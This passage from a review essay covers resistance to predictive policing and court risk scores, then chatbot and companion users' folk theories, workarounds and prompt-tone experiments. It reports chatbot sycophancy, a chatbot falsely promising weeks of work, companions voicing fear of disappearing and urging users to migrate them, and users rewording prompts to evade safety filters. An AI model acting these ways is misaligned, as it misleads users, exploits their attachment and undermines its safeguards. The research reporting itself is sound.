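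The trial's crime results were weak, as the table shows. It compares the number of crimes in and next to the squares with the number in the control districts.

| Condition | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness at roll call | 11% more | 56% more |
| Marked car | 31% fewer | 24% more |
| Unmarked car | 13% more | 4% more |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The marked-car result for property crime is compatible with anything from 73 percent fewer crimes to 78 percent more. The crime counts are also small. The project's web page, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, gives the 31 percent reduction as about three fewer crimes per district over three months. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, a review for the US Justice Department, rates the programme "ineffective". It calls two of the rises in violent crime significant,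 but the paper reports both as non-significant.

The results cannot show whether officers were right to distrust the squares, because the trial compared different ways of patrolling squares that the software had picked, and officers did not pick the squares in any district.

### Foot-dragging and data obfuscation

*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2020), by the sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, combines fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Brayne rode along with Los Angeles police officers and interviewed them. Christin studied courts that use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. In both places, supporters of the software described it as more objective and efficient than human judgement, but many of the people expected to use it feared that it would devalue their experience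 and help managers watch them.

Police officers and court staff resisted in two main ways. *Foot-dragging* means using a tool as little as one can get away with. *Data obfuscation* means withholding data or making it less informative.

Undark's *A Calculating Look at Criminal Justice* (2018) gives one example from the courts and one from the police. A prosecutor who found printed risk scores in defendants' files told Christin, "I didn't put much stock in it." Every patrol car in Los Angeles had an automatic locator, but the locators stayed off because the police union opposed them. Brayne explained that officers did not want a sergeant to see that they had stopped at Starbucks for 20 minutes. The department later switched the locators on, at least in its central bureau.

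Brayne and Christin found that police officers were under more direct pressure to use the software, while legal professionals could ignore it without consequences. They attribute the difference to the police department's stricter hierarchy and closer supervision. This may also explain why officers would resort to obfuscation, since a judge who can openly disregard a score has less need to tamper with the data behind it.

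Other court studies describe judges disregarding scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) finds that judges overwhelmingly ignore the recommendations of a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of the scores in four large American criminal courts. Christin's earlier *Algorithms in practice* compares courts with online newsrooms and finds foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism in both.

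Brayne and Christin's broadest claim is that prediction software moves discretion to places where it is harder to see, rather than removing it. This can happen with pretrial risk scores. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions and observed work at sites across eight American jurisdictions. The pretrial officers who administer the assessments can override the results before a hearing, and the defendant may never learn of it, whereas a judge who departs from a score does so in the hearing, where the defence can object.

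The same thing can happen in a police department. Even when software chooses where officers patrol, the officers still choose whom to stop, what to call an incident and whether to record it. A supervisor can see on a map that a car skipped its assigned square, but it is much harder to see that an officer let someone off with a warning.

### British, German and Swiss police

*The 'uberization of policing'?* (Sandhu and Fussey, 2020) reports that British officers also resisted crime prediction. The study draws on interviews in 2017 and 2019 with 40 people in four major police organisations, including frontline officers, analysts and software developers. A chief inspector was working on a phone app that would direct officers to a hotspot and give them a task there, such as a 20-minute foot patrol. He called this the "uberization of policing".

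The chief inspector and a developer expected officers to resist the app, so they proposed making it a game. An officer would score a point for reaching a hotspot and another for completing the task, and the force would publish the scores. The chief inspector's reason was that officers like to drive on fast main roads towards the city centre, so they miss hotspots on side streets. This fits with the Philadelphia officer discovering streets she had never patrolled.

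Some officers who knew about this plan said they would switch the app on but rarely follow it. Sandhu and Fussey describe this as gaming the gamification, though it would be gaming in the strict sense only if it earned the officer points. Other officers said they would switch the software off. All of these officers were describing their intentions, and Sandhu and Fussey did not report observations of patrols that might have shown whether officers acted on them.

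The British officers complained mainly that the software gave them information they already had. A detective inspector who tried a tool for predicting domestic violence said it identified people she already expected to be involved. A colleague who specialised in domestic violence felt disrespected by the idea that a machine could replace his expertise. Specialists also said the software did badly on crimes that victims rarely report, since those crimes are mostly missing from its data. Kent Police, whose trial of the PredPol software was among the best-known in Britain, did not renew its licence.

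Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese did field research in German and Swiss police forces for their book *Criminal Futures*. They treat crime prediction as a chain of work from data and software through analysts to patrols, so a forecast has an effect only if people at each step act on it. *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing* likewise concludes that officers' discretion still shapes how a department produces and uses predictions. It adds that the software need not make policing more remote, because local officers can use a forecast as a reason to contact residents.

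This European work makes it harder to blame resistance on one department or one product. But much of what Sandhu and Fussey call resistance is open scepticism, and their interviewees included senior officers who wanted patrols to question the software. An officer who drives past a hotspot is not using a workaround if his superiors have told him it is only a suggestion.

### Local knowledge or protected autonomy

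Officers may resist the model because they know things it does not account for, in which case its designers could learn from their behaviour. Or they may be protecting their autonomy, and perhaps avoiding scrutiny. Their resistance would then reveal more about their relations with management than about crime.

The complaint about retaliatory shootings supports the first explanation. It describes a mechanism and is consistent with published research, and a designer could test whether the software gives enough weight to recent shootings nearby. The specialists' point about unreported crimes is just as concrete. But the officer's statement that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life" was too general for designers to test.

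Philadelphia's crime maps are evidence for the second explanation. The maps used the same crime data as the forecasts, yet officers generally accepted them, and a supervisor invited the researchers to look at them to see where crime really happened. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers accepted maps of past crimes because they could interpret them as they liked, whereas the squares were instructions about where to go. That explanation concerns autonomy, but knowledge may also matter, because an officer who interprets a map can add information missing from the records.

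The locators in Los Angeles separate the two explanations better. A locator does not predict crime, so officers could not object that it lacked their knowledge of the streets. They objected because it would show supervisors where they were. Officers in Philadelphia complained about the squares even though their cars had no locators, but they did have to fill in daily logs. Avoiding surveillance therefore explains the Los Angeles case well but only partly explains the complaints in Philadelphia, where officers also worried about leaving colleagues without help.

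Officers' knowledge has gaps too, because they learn where crime happens largely from the places they patrol and the calls they answer. An officer who never drives down a side street will not know much about it. The British and American complaints also describe different problems. A forecast that only repeats what officers know may waste money, but it is not missing their knowledge.

A department could test the claim by asking officers to mark three squares before each shift, without seeing the software's choices. It could then count the crimes in both sets. Crimes that victims report would give the fairest comparison, since patrols have less influence over those records. There would be a strong case for building officers' knowledge into the model if their squares captured more crime than the software's, or if a combination captured more than either. Several Philadelphia officers asked for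 something similar when they told the researchers to ask street officers where the squares should go.

Judges may also override low risk scores to avoid losing votes. Economist Megan Stevenson found that when Kentucky made pretrial risk assessments mandatory in 2011, the share of defendants in detention fell by only four percentage points and later drifted back up. She told Undark that most judges are elected and face a lopsided risk. They can lose votes if a defendant they release commits a crime, while few people notice a defendant who stayed in jail unnecessarily. A judge who overrides a low score for this reason may have no information beyond what the score already includes.

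### How resistance gets into the data

When a department keeps using its software, the next forecasts draw on new records, which reflect what officers did. A British officer told Sandhu and Fussey that, as a result, "hotspots get hotter". Suppose two squares, A and B, each have 20 offences a month, and residents report eight in each. A patrol car assigned to A finds four more there. The records now show 12 offences in A and eight in B, so the software sends the car back to A, and the same thing happens the next month.

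Now suppose the officers think A is a waste of time and quietly patrol B instead. They find four offences there, which brings the records to 12 in B and eight in A, so the next forecast sends the car to B. The forecast now repeats the officers' choice, and the records seem to prove them right, as they would whatever their reason for choosing B.

An analyst could correct for this by accounting for how long cars spent in each square, but that requires knowing where the cars were. Switching off a locator to hide a coffee break therefore also removes the information needed to distinguish a high crime rate from heavy patrolling. Token use of an app can be worse than missing data, because the log may show a patrol in A that never took place. If A then has few recorded crimes, one analyst might conclude that the patrol deterred criminals and another that the forecast was wrong.

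Officers also affect the data when they classify incidents. A warning may leave no crime record, and two officers may label the same incident differently. *Foresight for ethical AI* points out that approximate or wrong times in police reports make a model less reliable if it depends on the order and timing of events. HunchLab could use crime trends over the previous three, seven and 14 days, as well as the police shift, so a wrong date or hour could put a burglary in the wrong period.

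The size of the problem depends on the type of crime. Police discover most drug offences themselves, so the records closely follow where officers go. Burglary and car theft, which HunchLab forecast in Philadelphia, usually enter the records because a victim reports them. Those records are incomplete too. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, a study of Chicago, notes that people's willingness to report crime varies with the type of crime, the community and their trust in the police. The field studies describe practices that should distort later forecasts, but they do not measure by how much.

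Software that ranks people instead of places can have the same problem. Operation Laser, a Los Angeles programme, originally gave people points for prior arrests and for each contact with the police. Officers paid more attention to people with many points, which led to more contacts and more points. According to Undark, a deputy chief said in 2018 that the department would stop giving points for contacts, because officers had no consistent idea of what counted as a "quality" contact.

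### People without a comparable workaround

Officers could influence the data through what they recorded, and a union represented them when they objected to the locators. But a person on the Operation Laser list could not switch anything off and, even if they knew about the list, could hardly prevent an officer from stopping them. Someone who did not know about the list had no reason to change their behaviour.

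Defendants have little more control. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) observes that they receive their final scores but rarely get a chance to examine or challenge a tool's recommendation. Most court tools are proprietary, so defendants' lawyers cannot inspect them either. The Public Safety Assessment, used in many American courts, is more open, but knowing its inputs does not help defendants much because they cannot change their age or criminal record before a hearing. Undark reports that in some cases being 19 appears to weigh as much as three assault and domestic violence counts.

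Residents can change the data by refusing to report crimes or talk to the police, but this is a poor workaround. It makes their neighbourhood look safer than it is, so it may reduce protection they want along with patrols they dislike. It also doesn't show the department why the reports stopped.

The difference matters to anyone who hopes to improve these systems by studying workarounds. Officers and judges leave many traces of their objections, such as skipped squares and overridden scores, but people who are wrongly stopped or detained leave few. The system may record a wrongful stop as one more police contact. A designer who relied on these traces would learn mostly about the problems of the people with power over the system.

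### Police use in 2025 and 2026

Residents and campaigners have had more success through politics. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts that the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in spring 2020 after years of local opposition. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, and Oakland's city council voted for a ban in January 2021. CrimeSolutions lists the Philadelphia programme as inactive.

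Crime prediction has not disappeared. HunchLab's developer sold it in 2018 to ShotSpotter, which renamed it ShotSpotter Missions. It is unclear how many departments outside the cities with bans still use such software in 2026. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. It does not prohibit forecasts about places, so European police may still use the kind of map that officers in Philadelphia disputed.

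## Interviews and forum studies of chatbot and companion users

People who use chatbots such as ChatGPT mostly have only the answers to go on, so they have to guess what produces them. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups in which laypeople tried to explain how chatbots work. The participants' folk theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what its character is like and what users can expect from it. They formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", experimenting with chatbots and comparing them to familiar objects. Li and colleagues conclude that the theories shape how people then deal with chatbots.

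### From beliefs to prompts

The language model behind a chatbot composes its answers piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. It consults outside documents only if the company has connected it to a search tool. However, users commonly believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, cite research in which students often expected ChatGPT to search for keywords. Someone who believes this has reason to type a few search terms and trust the answer as a stored fact.

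O'Brien and colleagues also read 500 conversations about Python programming in chat logs from 2023 and 2024. The models in these logs could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations, yet some users made requests that assumed the models could open web pages or run code. Some of these users may have been testing the limits, since a log does not record what a person believed. Many chatbots can now open web pages and run code, so a software update can make a false folk theory true, and the user may not notice.

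Chatbots' statements about themselves add to the confusion. One of the researchers knew of a user who asked a chatbot to do a task and was told it would take several weeks. The user came back weeks later to ask about progress, but the chatbot had done nothing in between.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react to nonsensical answers. It reports that people with a computing background or long experience treated such an answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting on its own, which they found uncanny and frightening.

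Interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* took cited and linked sources as assurance that an answer was accurate. They tended to verify an answer only when it contradicted what they already thought or when the stakes were high. A wrong answer that fits the user's assumptions and comes with links is therefore likely to go unnoticed.

### Users' explanations for flattery

Chatbot users often complain about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with more than 11 million members. The posts date from the second half of 2025. By a rough count of words, about 8 percent of the discussion concerned prompts or standing instructions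 meant to reduce flattery.

Many of these workarounds follow from a user's theory of how the chatbot works. One user thought ChatGPT guesses which answer a person is hoping for, and so removed all hints. The user recommended that someone who felt ill after eating a banana ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general, rather than whether bananas are an allergen. This probably produces a more balanced answer, but it withholds the fact that the person felt ill, which a doctor would want to know.

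Another user compared ChatGPT to a toddler who hears only the forbidden word, so gave it a list of permitted opening phrases instead of banned ones. A third changed "You are" to "Be" in the standing instructions, because "Be" sounds more like a command, and reported that the replies became robotic. Others asked the model to play a critical role or point out their blind spots, and some trained themselves to skip the compliments.

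Many users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep people engaged, which gave them less reason to expect that rewording their prompts would help. One pointed to an apparent copy of the hidden instructions for GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, which included an instruction to match the user's tone. That is better evidence than an impression, though matching someone's tone is not the same as agreeing with them. Some users moved to a competitor or stopped confiding in any chatbot.

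A few users blamed sycophancy on training with human ratings, because people tend to rate answers that agree with them higher. Noshin and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy to the same cause. If this is right, the company wants good answers but trains the model on a proxy, human approval, and these users identified the misspecified objective from outside the company.

Users' memory of events was less reliable. One user recalled that GPT-4o was objective in April 2025 and became sycophantic after May, but OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to that model in April. Informal tests produced better evidence. One user, who suspected ChatGPT of approving everything about their start-up, gave it deliberately bad business ideas, and it approved those too.

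A company could not simply act on the complaints about sycophancy, because users want different things. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9 percent of the discussion expressed serious concern about it and about 10 percent expressed positive feelings. The second group included people dealing with trauma or isolation, who valued the kind of reassurance that can be a fault in a business review.

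### Prompts as folklore

Advice about prompts spreads as people copy it and make small changes. Gunderson (2025), in *Don't worry about formalities*, followed one example on X. In 2024 a user called @eigenrobot posted three versions of their standing instructions for ChatGPT. The October version collected about 7,700 bookmarks, and other people adapted what they called the "eigenprompt" to their own tastes and discussed the results. Bookmarks show interest rather than use, so the number of people who used the prompt is unknown.

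The instructions call for sarcasm, disagreement and internet slang instead of the usual politeness. Gunderson reads them as a draft of the relationship their author wants with the model, and as a collection of folk theories. For example, telling the model to respond dismissively to irritating requests assumes that it can be irritated, and an attempt to get past content rules relies on a guess about how those rules work. Gunderson calls such prompts algorithmic folklore, meaning creative practices that develop between people and automated systems.

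The eigenprompt clearly changes the tone of the answers. In February 2025 someone posted a chatbot's advice on dancing to electronic music, and strangers recognised the prompt before the poster confirmed it. One wrote that they "can smell eigenprompt from a mile out". This amounts to a small blind test, although nobody counted the people who failed to recognise the prompt, and it doesn't show whether the prompt improved the advice.

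Politeness is a more widespread practice. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) points out that courtesy between people protects "face", or social standing, which a chatbot does not have. The extra words also use energy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of "please" and "thank you" at tens of millions of dollars a year but called it "money well spent". People may be polite out of habit or "futuristic caution", and the cautious users are being strategic if they think a future AI might hold rudeness against them.

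Some polite phrases also give the model implicit feedback. In one of the paper's examples, the user thanks the chatbot for its "great length" before asking it not to move on to later topics. By complimenting the length, the user indicates that the model should keep it. A bare "please" carries much less information. Other popular advice is to offer the model a tip or to threaten it, but only controlled comparisons can show whether these tactics or politeness improve the answers.

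### When a company changes a companion

People who use a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner have the most to lose when its behaviour changes. Replika is an app built for such relationships. In February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, it stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. Fabes (2026) recounts in *Me and My Bot* that users flooded Reddit with posts about grief and betrayal, and that moderators of the Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources. The company's chief executive later acknowledged that after the update a companion's "personality was gone". Within weeks the company began restoring what it had removed.

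ChatGPT users went through something similar on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o with little warning. OpenAI reinstated the older model after a backlash. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user who described the lost week as crushing and the model's return as one of the five best days of their life. Another had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access. One user cried when her companion of ten months, whom she called her husband, rejected her for the first time. She blamed changes OpenAI had made to the restored model.

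In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) measured the reaction to GPT-5's release on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They scored the emotional tone of the words in 41,867 posts and comments. The tone had been growing slightly more positive before the release and grew slightly more negative afterwards, with little change on the day itself. Some of the change may come from new members rather than a change of mood among existing ones, because the forum was growing quickly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported more than 27,000 members, and Lee and colleagues later reported more than 75,000.

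The grief shows that users wanted their companion to stay recognisably the same, which OpenAI had not protected. From their point of view, the company's objective was misspecified. This does not mean OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o unchanged. The model was known for flattery, which may be part of why people became attached to it. Some respondents to Lee and colleagues' survey preferred GPT-5, and one was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

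### Preserving a companion

Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied the same forum before Lee and colleagues did. They analyzed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024, when the forum began, to August 2025. Software grouped posts with similar meanings, a language model suggested a label for each group, and the researchers checked the labels. One of the six themes, coping with model updates and loss, accounted for 16.73 percent of the posts, or about 252.

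Within that theme, 22.22 percent of the posts (about 56, or just under 4 percent of the whole sample) dealt with preservation strategies and rituals. This probably understates interest in the subject, because posts under a separate, ChatGPT-specific theme also gave advice on keeping a companion's personality stable. In Lee and colleagues' larger sample, which included comments and ran later into 2025, a third of the discussion was about model changes or ways of dealing with them.

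Lee and colleagues also collected 502 survey responses, kept 43 after discarding spam and doubtful answers, and interviewed 13 people. Most of the interviewees had started using a chatbot for work or creative projects, not to find a partner. Some background on how chatbots work helps explain their methods of preserving a chatbot partner.

A model's reply depends on the model itself, which the company fixes in training, and on the text the model receives with each message. That text includes the recent conversation, the company's hidden instructions, any standing instructions from the user and any notes saved by a memory feature. When a company replaces the model, users can keep at most their share of the text. Every preservation practice works on that text, the user's own feelings, or both.

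Many interviewees used "anchor words", phrases or private jokes that they repeated after an update to bring back the companion's old personality. Lee and colleagues say this ties the personality to "a stable representation in the LLM's latent space", meaning the model's internal encoding of language. But they did not examine any model, and a new model has a different internal encoding, so their explanation is doubtful for updates that replace the model, which worried people most.

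A simpler explanation is that the phrase works as a cue when other text explains it. Suppose a couple always say goodnight with "the lantern's lit". If the saved notes include an instruction to answer this phrase with a dry, affectionate reply from "Tom", a new model can follow it. Without the notes, the model has only three odd words and no way to work out their private meaning. It may still reply warmly, because the words sound warm, and the user may take this for recognition.

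One interviewee went further and tried to get the word "sunflower" into the training data of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as an anchor for later versions. Lee and colleagues do not report whether it worked. One person's conversations would normally be a tiny part of the training data, if Anthropic used them at all.

Users keep long records of milestones, past conversations and the companion's character, sometimes in outside programs such as Google Docs. One forum post recommended asking the companion to describe its own style, saving the description as its "voice DNA" and pasting it into the standing instructions whenever the personality drifted. Users see such a document as the essence of the companion.

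The description is technically a set of instructions, and it can work even if the model's account of itself is wrong. Saved conversations may work better because they give the new model examples to imitate. Neither can carry over habits that came from the old model's training and that nobody wrote down. Space is also limited, so several interviewees regularly had to prune their documents.

*Moving to another provider.* Interviewees who were angry with OpenAI copied their records and instructions to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer. They believed the companion was a collection of traits that could exist on any platform. One said her companion on Grok "still says all the same things" but was perhaps a little less poetic. Another accepted that his would be somewhat different. A similar but not identical companion is about what one would expect if the records and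 instructions move but the model does not.

*Daily rituals.* One forum member credited a shared ritual, apparently involving a cup of tea, with helping the relationship continue from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without the coldness others had felt. The same post recommended keeping logs, writing custom instructions and retelling old stories to the new model. Those three practices give the model useful text, so the tea may have had no effect on the companion's behaviour. It could still have comforted the user, which may have been its main purpose.

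Interviewees reported that the chatbots themselves had prompted some of these practices by asking for memory documents, encouraging the move to another provider or expressing fear of disappearing. Lee and colleagues think this probably motivated people to act. After months of romantic conversation, a model can easily produce what a frightened partner would say, whether or not it feels any fear. A company that treated memory documents as evidence of what users want would therefore be counting some demand that its own product had created.

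Companion users also disagreed about how far to go in getting around safety filters. Some reworded messages or added instructions to avoid setting them off. One interviewee refused to use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat such filters, because it would be "like trying to hack it". She mentioned no pressure from others, so this was a personal scruple rather than an informal norm. The reaction to discussing whether companions have a mind was closer to a norm. An interviewee said that people who raised the subject on Reddit were told they were mentally ill and should "go touch grass".

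While both models are still available, users could test whether their saved documents preserve the old one. They could send the same messages to the old model, the new model with the documents, and the new model without them, then have a friend shuffle the replies and try to guess which model wrote each. If they could not tell the old model from the new one with documents, the documents would have preserved what they could recognise. If the documents made no difference to their guesses, the comfort users took from saving them must have come from something other than preserving the model.

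### Correcting a companion's prejudices

Users sometimes want to change a companion instead of preserving it. Fan, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, studied people who tried to correct companions that made sexist, racist or otherwise discriminatory remarks. They chose 77 complaints from seven Chinese and Western social media platforms, 48 of them about misogyny. They then interviewed 20 people who had posted complaints and tried to fix the problem, and watched them try again during the interview.

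The interviewees held three folk theories, often more than one at once. All 20 saw the companion as a baby that learns from its users and can be corrupted by bad ones. Seventeen also saw it as a machine that reflects its data and its developers' mistakes, and eleven as a "cosplayer" playing a prejudiced character. The theories imply different remedies, though people did not always choose one that matched their theories. The table lists the seven strategies that Fan and colleagues identified, and its last column describes what each would change in a typical companion app.

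| Strategy | Interviewees | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete part of the chat, or regenerate or rewrite a reply | 6 deleted, 6 regenerated or rewrote | The conversation the model receives next |
| Give a low rating | 9 | Nothing in the current chat, possibly later training |
| Reason with the companion | 11 | Adds arguments to the conversation |
| Speak gently | 6 | Adds examples of a gentle tone |
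| Express anger | 7 | Adds complaints to the conversation |
| Edit the character's settings | 8 | The standing description of the character |
| Step outside the role-play with a note in brackets | At least 4 | Adds an instruction to the conversation |

Most interviewees thought that patient reasoning and gentleness worked best in the long run, as with a child. But one noticed that a companion she had made gentler through long conversation became discriminatory again when she talked to it from a new account. This suggests that her influence was stored in the conversation and had not changed the model.

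An apology is also a poor sign of success. Interviewees wanted a less prejudiced companion, but they could see only whether it apologised or agreed. One reported that a companion would argue at first, then gradually yield until it fully accepted the interviewee's view. A sycophantic model would do the same for a user with the opposite view. Another interviewee found that a note in brackets brought a quick apology but didn't change the character's prejudice.

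Two interviewees spent hours trying to correct a companion by arguing with it, failed and felt worse as a result. Deleting the offending part of a chat was quicker, but some hesitated because they felt they would be erasing a partner's memories. One asked whether the interviewer would make a boyfriend forget several months because of something he had said in anger. Designers who see little use of the delete button might therefore wrongly conclude that few people were offended.

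Nine interviewees gave low ratings, some of them for other people's benefit. One reasoned that the companion learns from everybody, so good users can improve it for all. This strategy has the opposite aim to that of Roy's machinists, who hid what they knew from the company. Low ratings help others only if the company trains on them. A rewritten reply gives the company more information than a low rating because it shows what the user wanted.

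Even good corrections would be hard to apply to everyone. One interviewee edited offensive characters but generally did not mind some prejudice from a "playboy" she had chosen to talk to, and found it fitting. A company that trained one model on all such corrections would have to know which character the user had asked for. It would also have to guard against users teaching companions to be abusive, which several interviewees feared. They had some reason to fear this, since Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly turned racist in 2016 after talking to people on Twitter.

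### Who posts, and about what

These studies draw mostly on enthusiasts. Fan and colleagues interviewed only people who had used companions for more than six months and at least five hours a week. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used only the top-ranked posts, which favours stories other members liked. Occasional users who don't much mind when a companion changes would hardly appear in either study.

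As with the drivers' forums, the findings depend on which posts are chosen. Fabes searched eight groups of companion forums for words such as "soulmate" and "attached", which should have favoured posts about love. Yet only 45 percent of the 5,504 posts were about the writer's own relationship with a bot. Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, used strict filters to narrow 1.38 million posts to 3,383 in which people disclosed a romance with an AI. Even in these posts, the discussion moved over the years from intimacy towards platform rules and technical trouble. Companies may have interfered more, or people who are happy in these relationships may post less once the novelty wears off.

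Forum rules hide some of members' beliefs from researchers. The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ban discussion of whether AI is conscious, so a researcher who counted folk theories there would find few about consciousness, however many members held them. Lee and colleagues also left questions about companions' human qualities out of the version of their survey they shared on that forum, because the questions had raised concerns about implying that AI is conscious.

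Forum posts are better evidence of what users believe than of what works, because a user who reports that a practice worked has usually tried several things at once, has nothing to compare the result with and badly wants the companion back. People who succeed are also more likely to stay on the forum. Someone who moved a companion to another provider, found that it no longer seemed like the same companion and gave up has little reason to stay and write about it.

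## Experiments on users' beliefs and strategic behaviour

Experimenters can make the comparison that forum posts lack. They can send a model the same question a hundred times with a phrase that users favour and a hundred times without it, then compare the number of correct answers. They can also experiment on users by keeping the software the same and changing what those users believe about it.

### Orders, bribes and threats

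GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the right field get about 65 percent of them right. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put each question to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, 100 times in each of four wordings. One wording began with "Please" and another with "I order you to".

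GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often after "Please" than after "I order you to" on one question, and 63 points less often on another. These were the largest of 198 gaps, but they are far too big to be chance over 100 attempts each, so the wording did change the answers. Across the whole test, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The only significant overall difference was that GPT-4o mini got about 7 percent more of the questions right in most of its attempts after "Please". A user who finds that politeness helps with one question may therefore be correct, but may have learned nothing about whether it will help with the next one.

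Telling the models what format to answer in had a clearer effect. Without that instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by about 9 points, and GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12. The share they got right most of the time barely changed, so the instruction seems to have improved the models' consistency rather than their knowledge.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has said that models "tend to do better if you threaten them". In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared a plain prompt with eight additions. Two offered tips, one of $1,000 and the other of a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR, and one pleaded that the answer mattered for the user's career. Another told the model to act as an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment, and the last was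 a mock email warning that the model would be shut down if it made a single mistake.

The researchers tested all nine prompts on five models, asking each model every question 25 times per prompt. They used the 198 GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Each model therefore gave 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

Testing eight additions on five models gives 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each test. If no addition had any effect, about two of the 40 would look significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers found five significant differences on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, so chance probably does not explain them all. But 14 of the 15 were in two Gemini models from Google, and some were drops in score that occurred because the models replied to the mock email instead of answering the question. The cancer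 story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's engineering score by nearly ten points but had no comparable effect on any other model. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Rudeness

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones, from "Would you be so kind" to "You poor creature", and ran each version ten times. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8 percent for the very polite prompts to 84.8 percent for the very rude ones. Live Science listed the experiment's limits in its article but not in the headline, *Being mean to ChatGPT increases its accuracy*.

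A four-point gap on a 50-question test is a difference of two questions. Dobariya and Kumar tested whether the gap was consistent over the ten runs. This shows that GPT-4o would probably score about the same on those 50 questions again, but not that insults would help with 50 others. An insult that tips two answers from wrong to right may do so in nearly every run, making the gap look very reliable. Yet a change of wording that flips two answers at random will flip both in favour of the insult one time in four.

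The GPQA results suggest how this could happen. If wording changes accuracy on one question by 60 points, it changes the average of a 50-question test by 1.2 points, so three or four such questions favouring the same wording would produce the whole gap. ChatGPT also wrote the questions and the answer key, and a couple of errors in the key would matter in a test this small.

A follow-up by Dobariya and Kumar (2026), also called *Mind Your Tone*, repeated the 50-question test in February 2026. This time GPT-4o scored 82.2 percent with very polite prompts and 82.6 percent with very rude ones, a difference of 0.4 percentage points, and neutral prompts scored lowest. Dobariya and Kumar then gave four models 570 questions from 57 subjects, adding threats and flattery to the tones tested. The table shows average accuracy for five of the seven tones.

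| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threatening | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.5 |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by about 11 points, or 63 questions out of 570, which is too many to dismiss. They raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about seven questions. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that hostile wording sets off safety checks in one model and extra reasoning in the other, but they call this speculative because the companies do not disclose enough to test it. GPT-5-nano may also sometimes have responded to the threat instead of giving an answer letter, as the Gemini models did with the mock email.

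Other tests mostly found smaller effects. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three models 1,446 questions in three tones. The models usually scored slightly lower with rude prompts than with neutral or polite ones, but only four of the 54 comparisons within subjects were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 88.6 percent on 570 questions with flattery and 88.5 percent with very polite prompts.

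Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, added short expressions of six emotions to prompts and tested three openly available models on six tests. Accuracy usually changed little, and making the emotion stronger had little further effect. They then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, based on which emotions had led to correct answers on similar questions. This worked more reliably than any fixed emotional style, so some of the variation between questions is predictable. But the program learned from thousands of questions with known answers, which a chatbot user does not have.

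These 2026 papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether tone affects the accuracy of the leading models of late 2026. The effects in the table vary too much between models to assume that the old results, in either direction, apply to newer models.

### Wording that changes advice and compliance

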